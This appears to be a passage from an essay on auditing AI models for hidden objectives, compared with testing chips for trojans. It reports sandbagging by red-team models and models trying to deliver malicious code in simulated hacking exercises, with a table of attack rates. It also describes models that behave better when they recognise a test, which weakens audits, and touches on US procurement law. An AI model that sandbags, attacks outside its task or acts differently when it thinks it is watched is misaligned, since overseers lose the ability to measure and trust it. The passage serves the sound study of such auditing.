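Red teams and enemies both design their trojans, but an objective that a model learns in training has a different origin from one that researchers plant to test an audit. Audit scores on planted objectives are therefore weaker evidence about real models than trojan tests are about real chips.

Tests on planted behaviors could overstate or understate how easily auditors would find behaviors that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find, because a short period of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A tendency that developed gradually might be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models may have been harder to catch than accidental ones, because their red team trained the behavior in directly and the models did not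 have to plan it in written reasoning that an auditor could read.

The best evidence about a tendency nobody planted comes from a separate incident with Mythos 5 during Anthropic's own security testing. Anthropic found biased reasoning there too, and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. It investigated the training and found no single root cause. The bias had decreased in later models, and Anthropic attributes this to changes in training, with some evidence. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

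This result is more worrying than the successful audit in January, because the developer had full access to the model and missed a serious fault. But it is not a confirmed case of deceptive alignment, because a strong tendency to finish the task regardless of the evidence could explain the behavior without any plan to deceive the trainers.

### Models that recognize a test

Testing amplification works for chips because an untrusted chip receives scrambled inputs and cannot distinguish a test from real use. Language models can often tell the difference, and if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in real use.

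Järviniemi and colleagues examined this problem in a broader experiment with 100 simulated hacking exercises and eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
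|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

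GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might have attacked if it had been more capable or the task had been easier. A tester can therefore learn little about a model's aims by counting bad actions without also knowing why the model didn't attack. The model's written reasoning helps, but it comes from the model under investigation and may not reflect what caused its behavior.

The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would act as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it recognized the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit the drop in attacks to better alignment.

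A simple calculation shows how much recognition would be needed to explain the whole improvement. Suppose a new model would still attack 60% of the time when it did not suspect a test, and never when it did. If it recognized a share r of the tests, its measured attack rate would be

(1 − r) × 60%

To bring the rate down to 1%, the model would have to recognize about 98% of the tests. A model could recognize a test without writing that it has, so a search of its reasoning can underestimate r.

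Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought the targets were imaginary, and it might be more careful with real ones. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. In the July incident, Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated, but the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behavior just because the model called its surroundings fake.

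Better access to a model's internal activity has not yet solved the problem that a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses a test in which an investigator examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice the model made in 43% of the audit conversations, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot adjust the audit's results for the effect. Similarly, AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but it could not rule out that the models acted differently because they knew about the test.

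The results also weaken another defense borrowed from chips, buying from several makers and comparing the products. Six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least once, and they came from two competing companies. Developers use similar methods and data, so their models may learn similar faults. If so, the formula for independent foundries, in which each additional supplier multiplies the risk by a small number, would greatly underestimate the risk.

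### A law written for saboteurs

The definition of "supply chain risk" in US procurement law fits a hardware trojan much better than a learned objective. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets senior defense officials exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems because of this risk. The statute defines it as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system to spy on it or impair it. A foreign agent who added shadow mode to a military processor would fit every part of that definition, whereas a learned objective is an unwanted function that no adversary introduced.

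In March 2026, the department designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk. The dispute arose from the company's refusal to allow the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, not from the discovery of a hidden function. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation.

Suppose instead that government testers found that a loyal American company's model had learned to cheat on tasks its users could not check. On a plain reading, Section 3252 would not apply, because there would be no adversary and no malicious act. The department could still reject the model for failing to meet the department's requirements. Excluding the supplier might not solve the problem if competing models had learned the same behavior.

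Instruction 5200.44 comes closer to what is needed because its standard, that a system should work "only as intended", applies regardless of who or what caused any other behavior. It therefore covers a learned objective as well as a trojan. To apply it to a general-purpose model, however, the department would have to specify what it intends the model to do in situations nobody foresaw.
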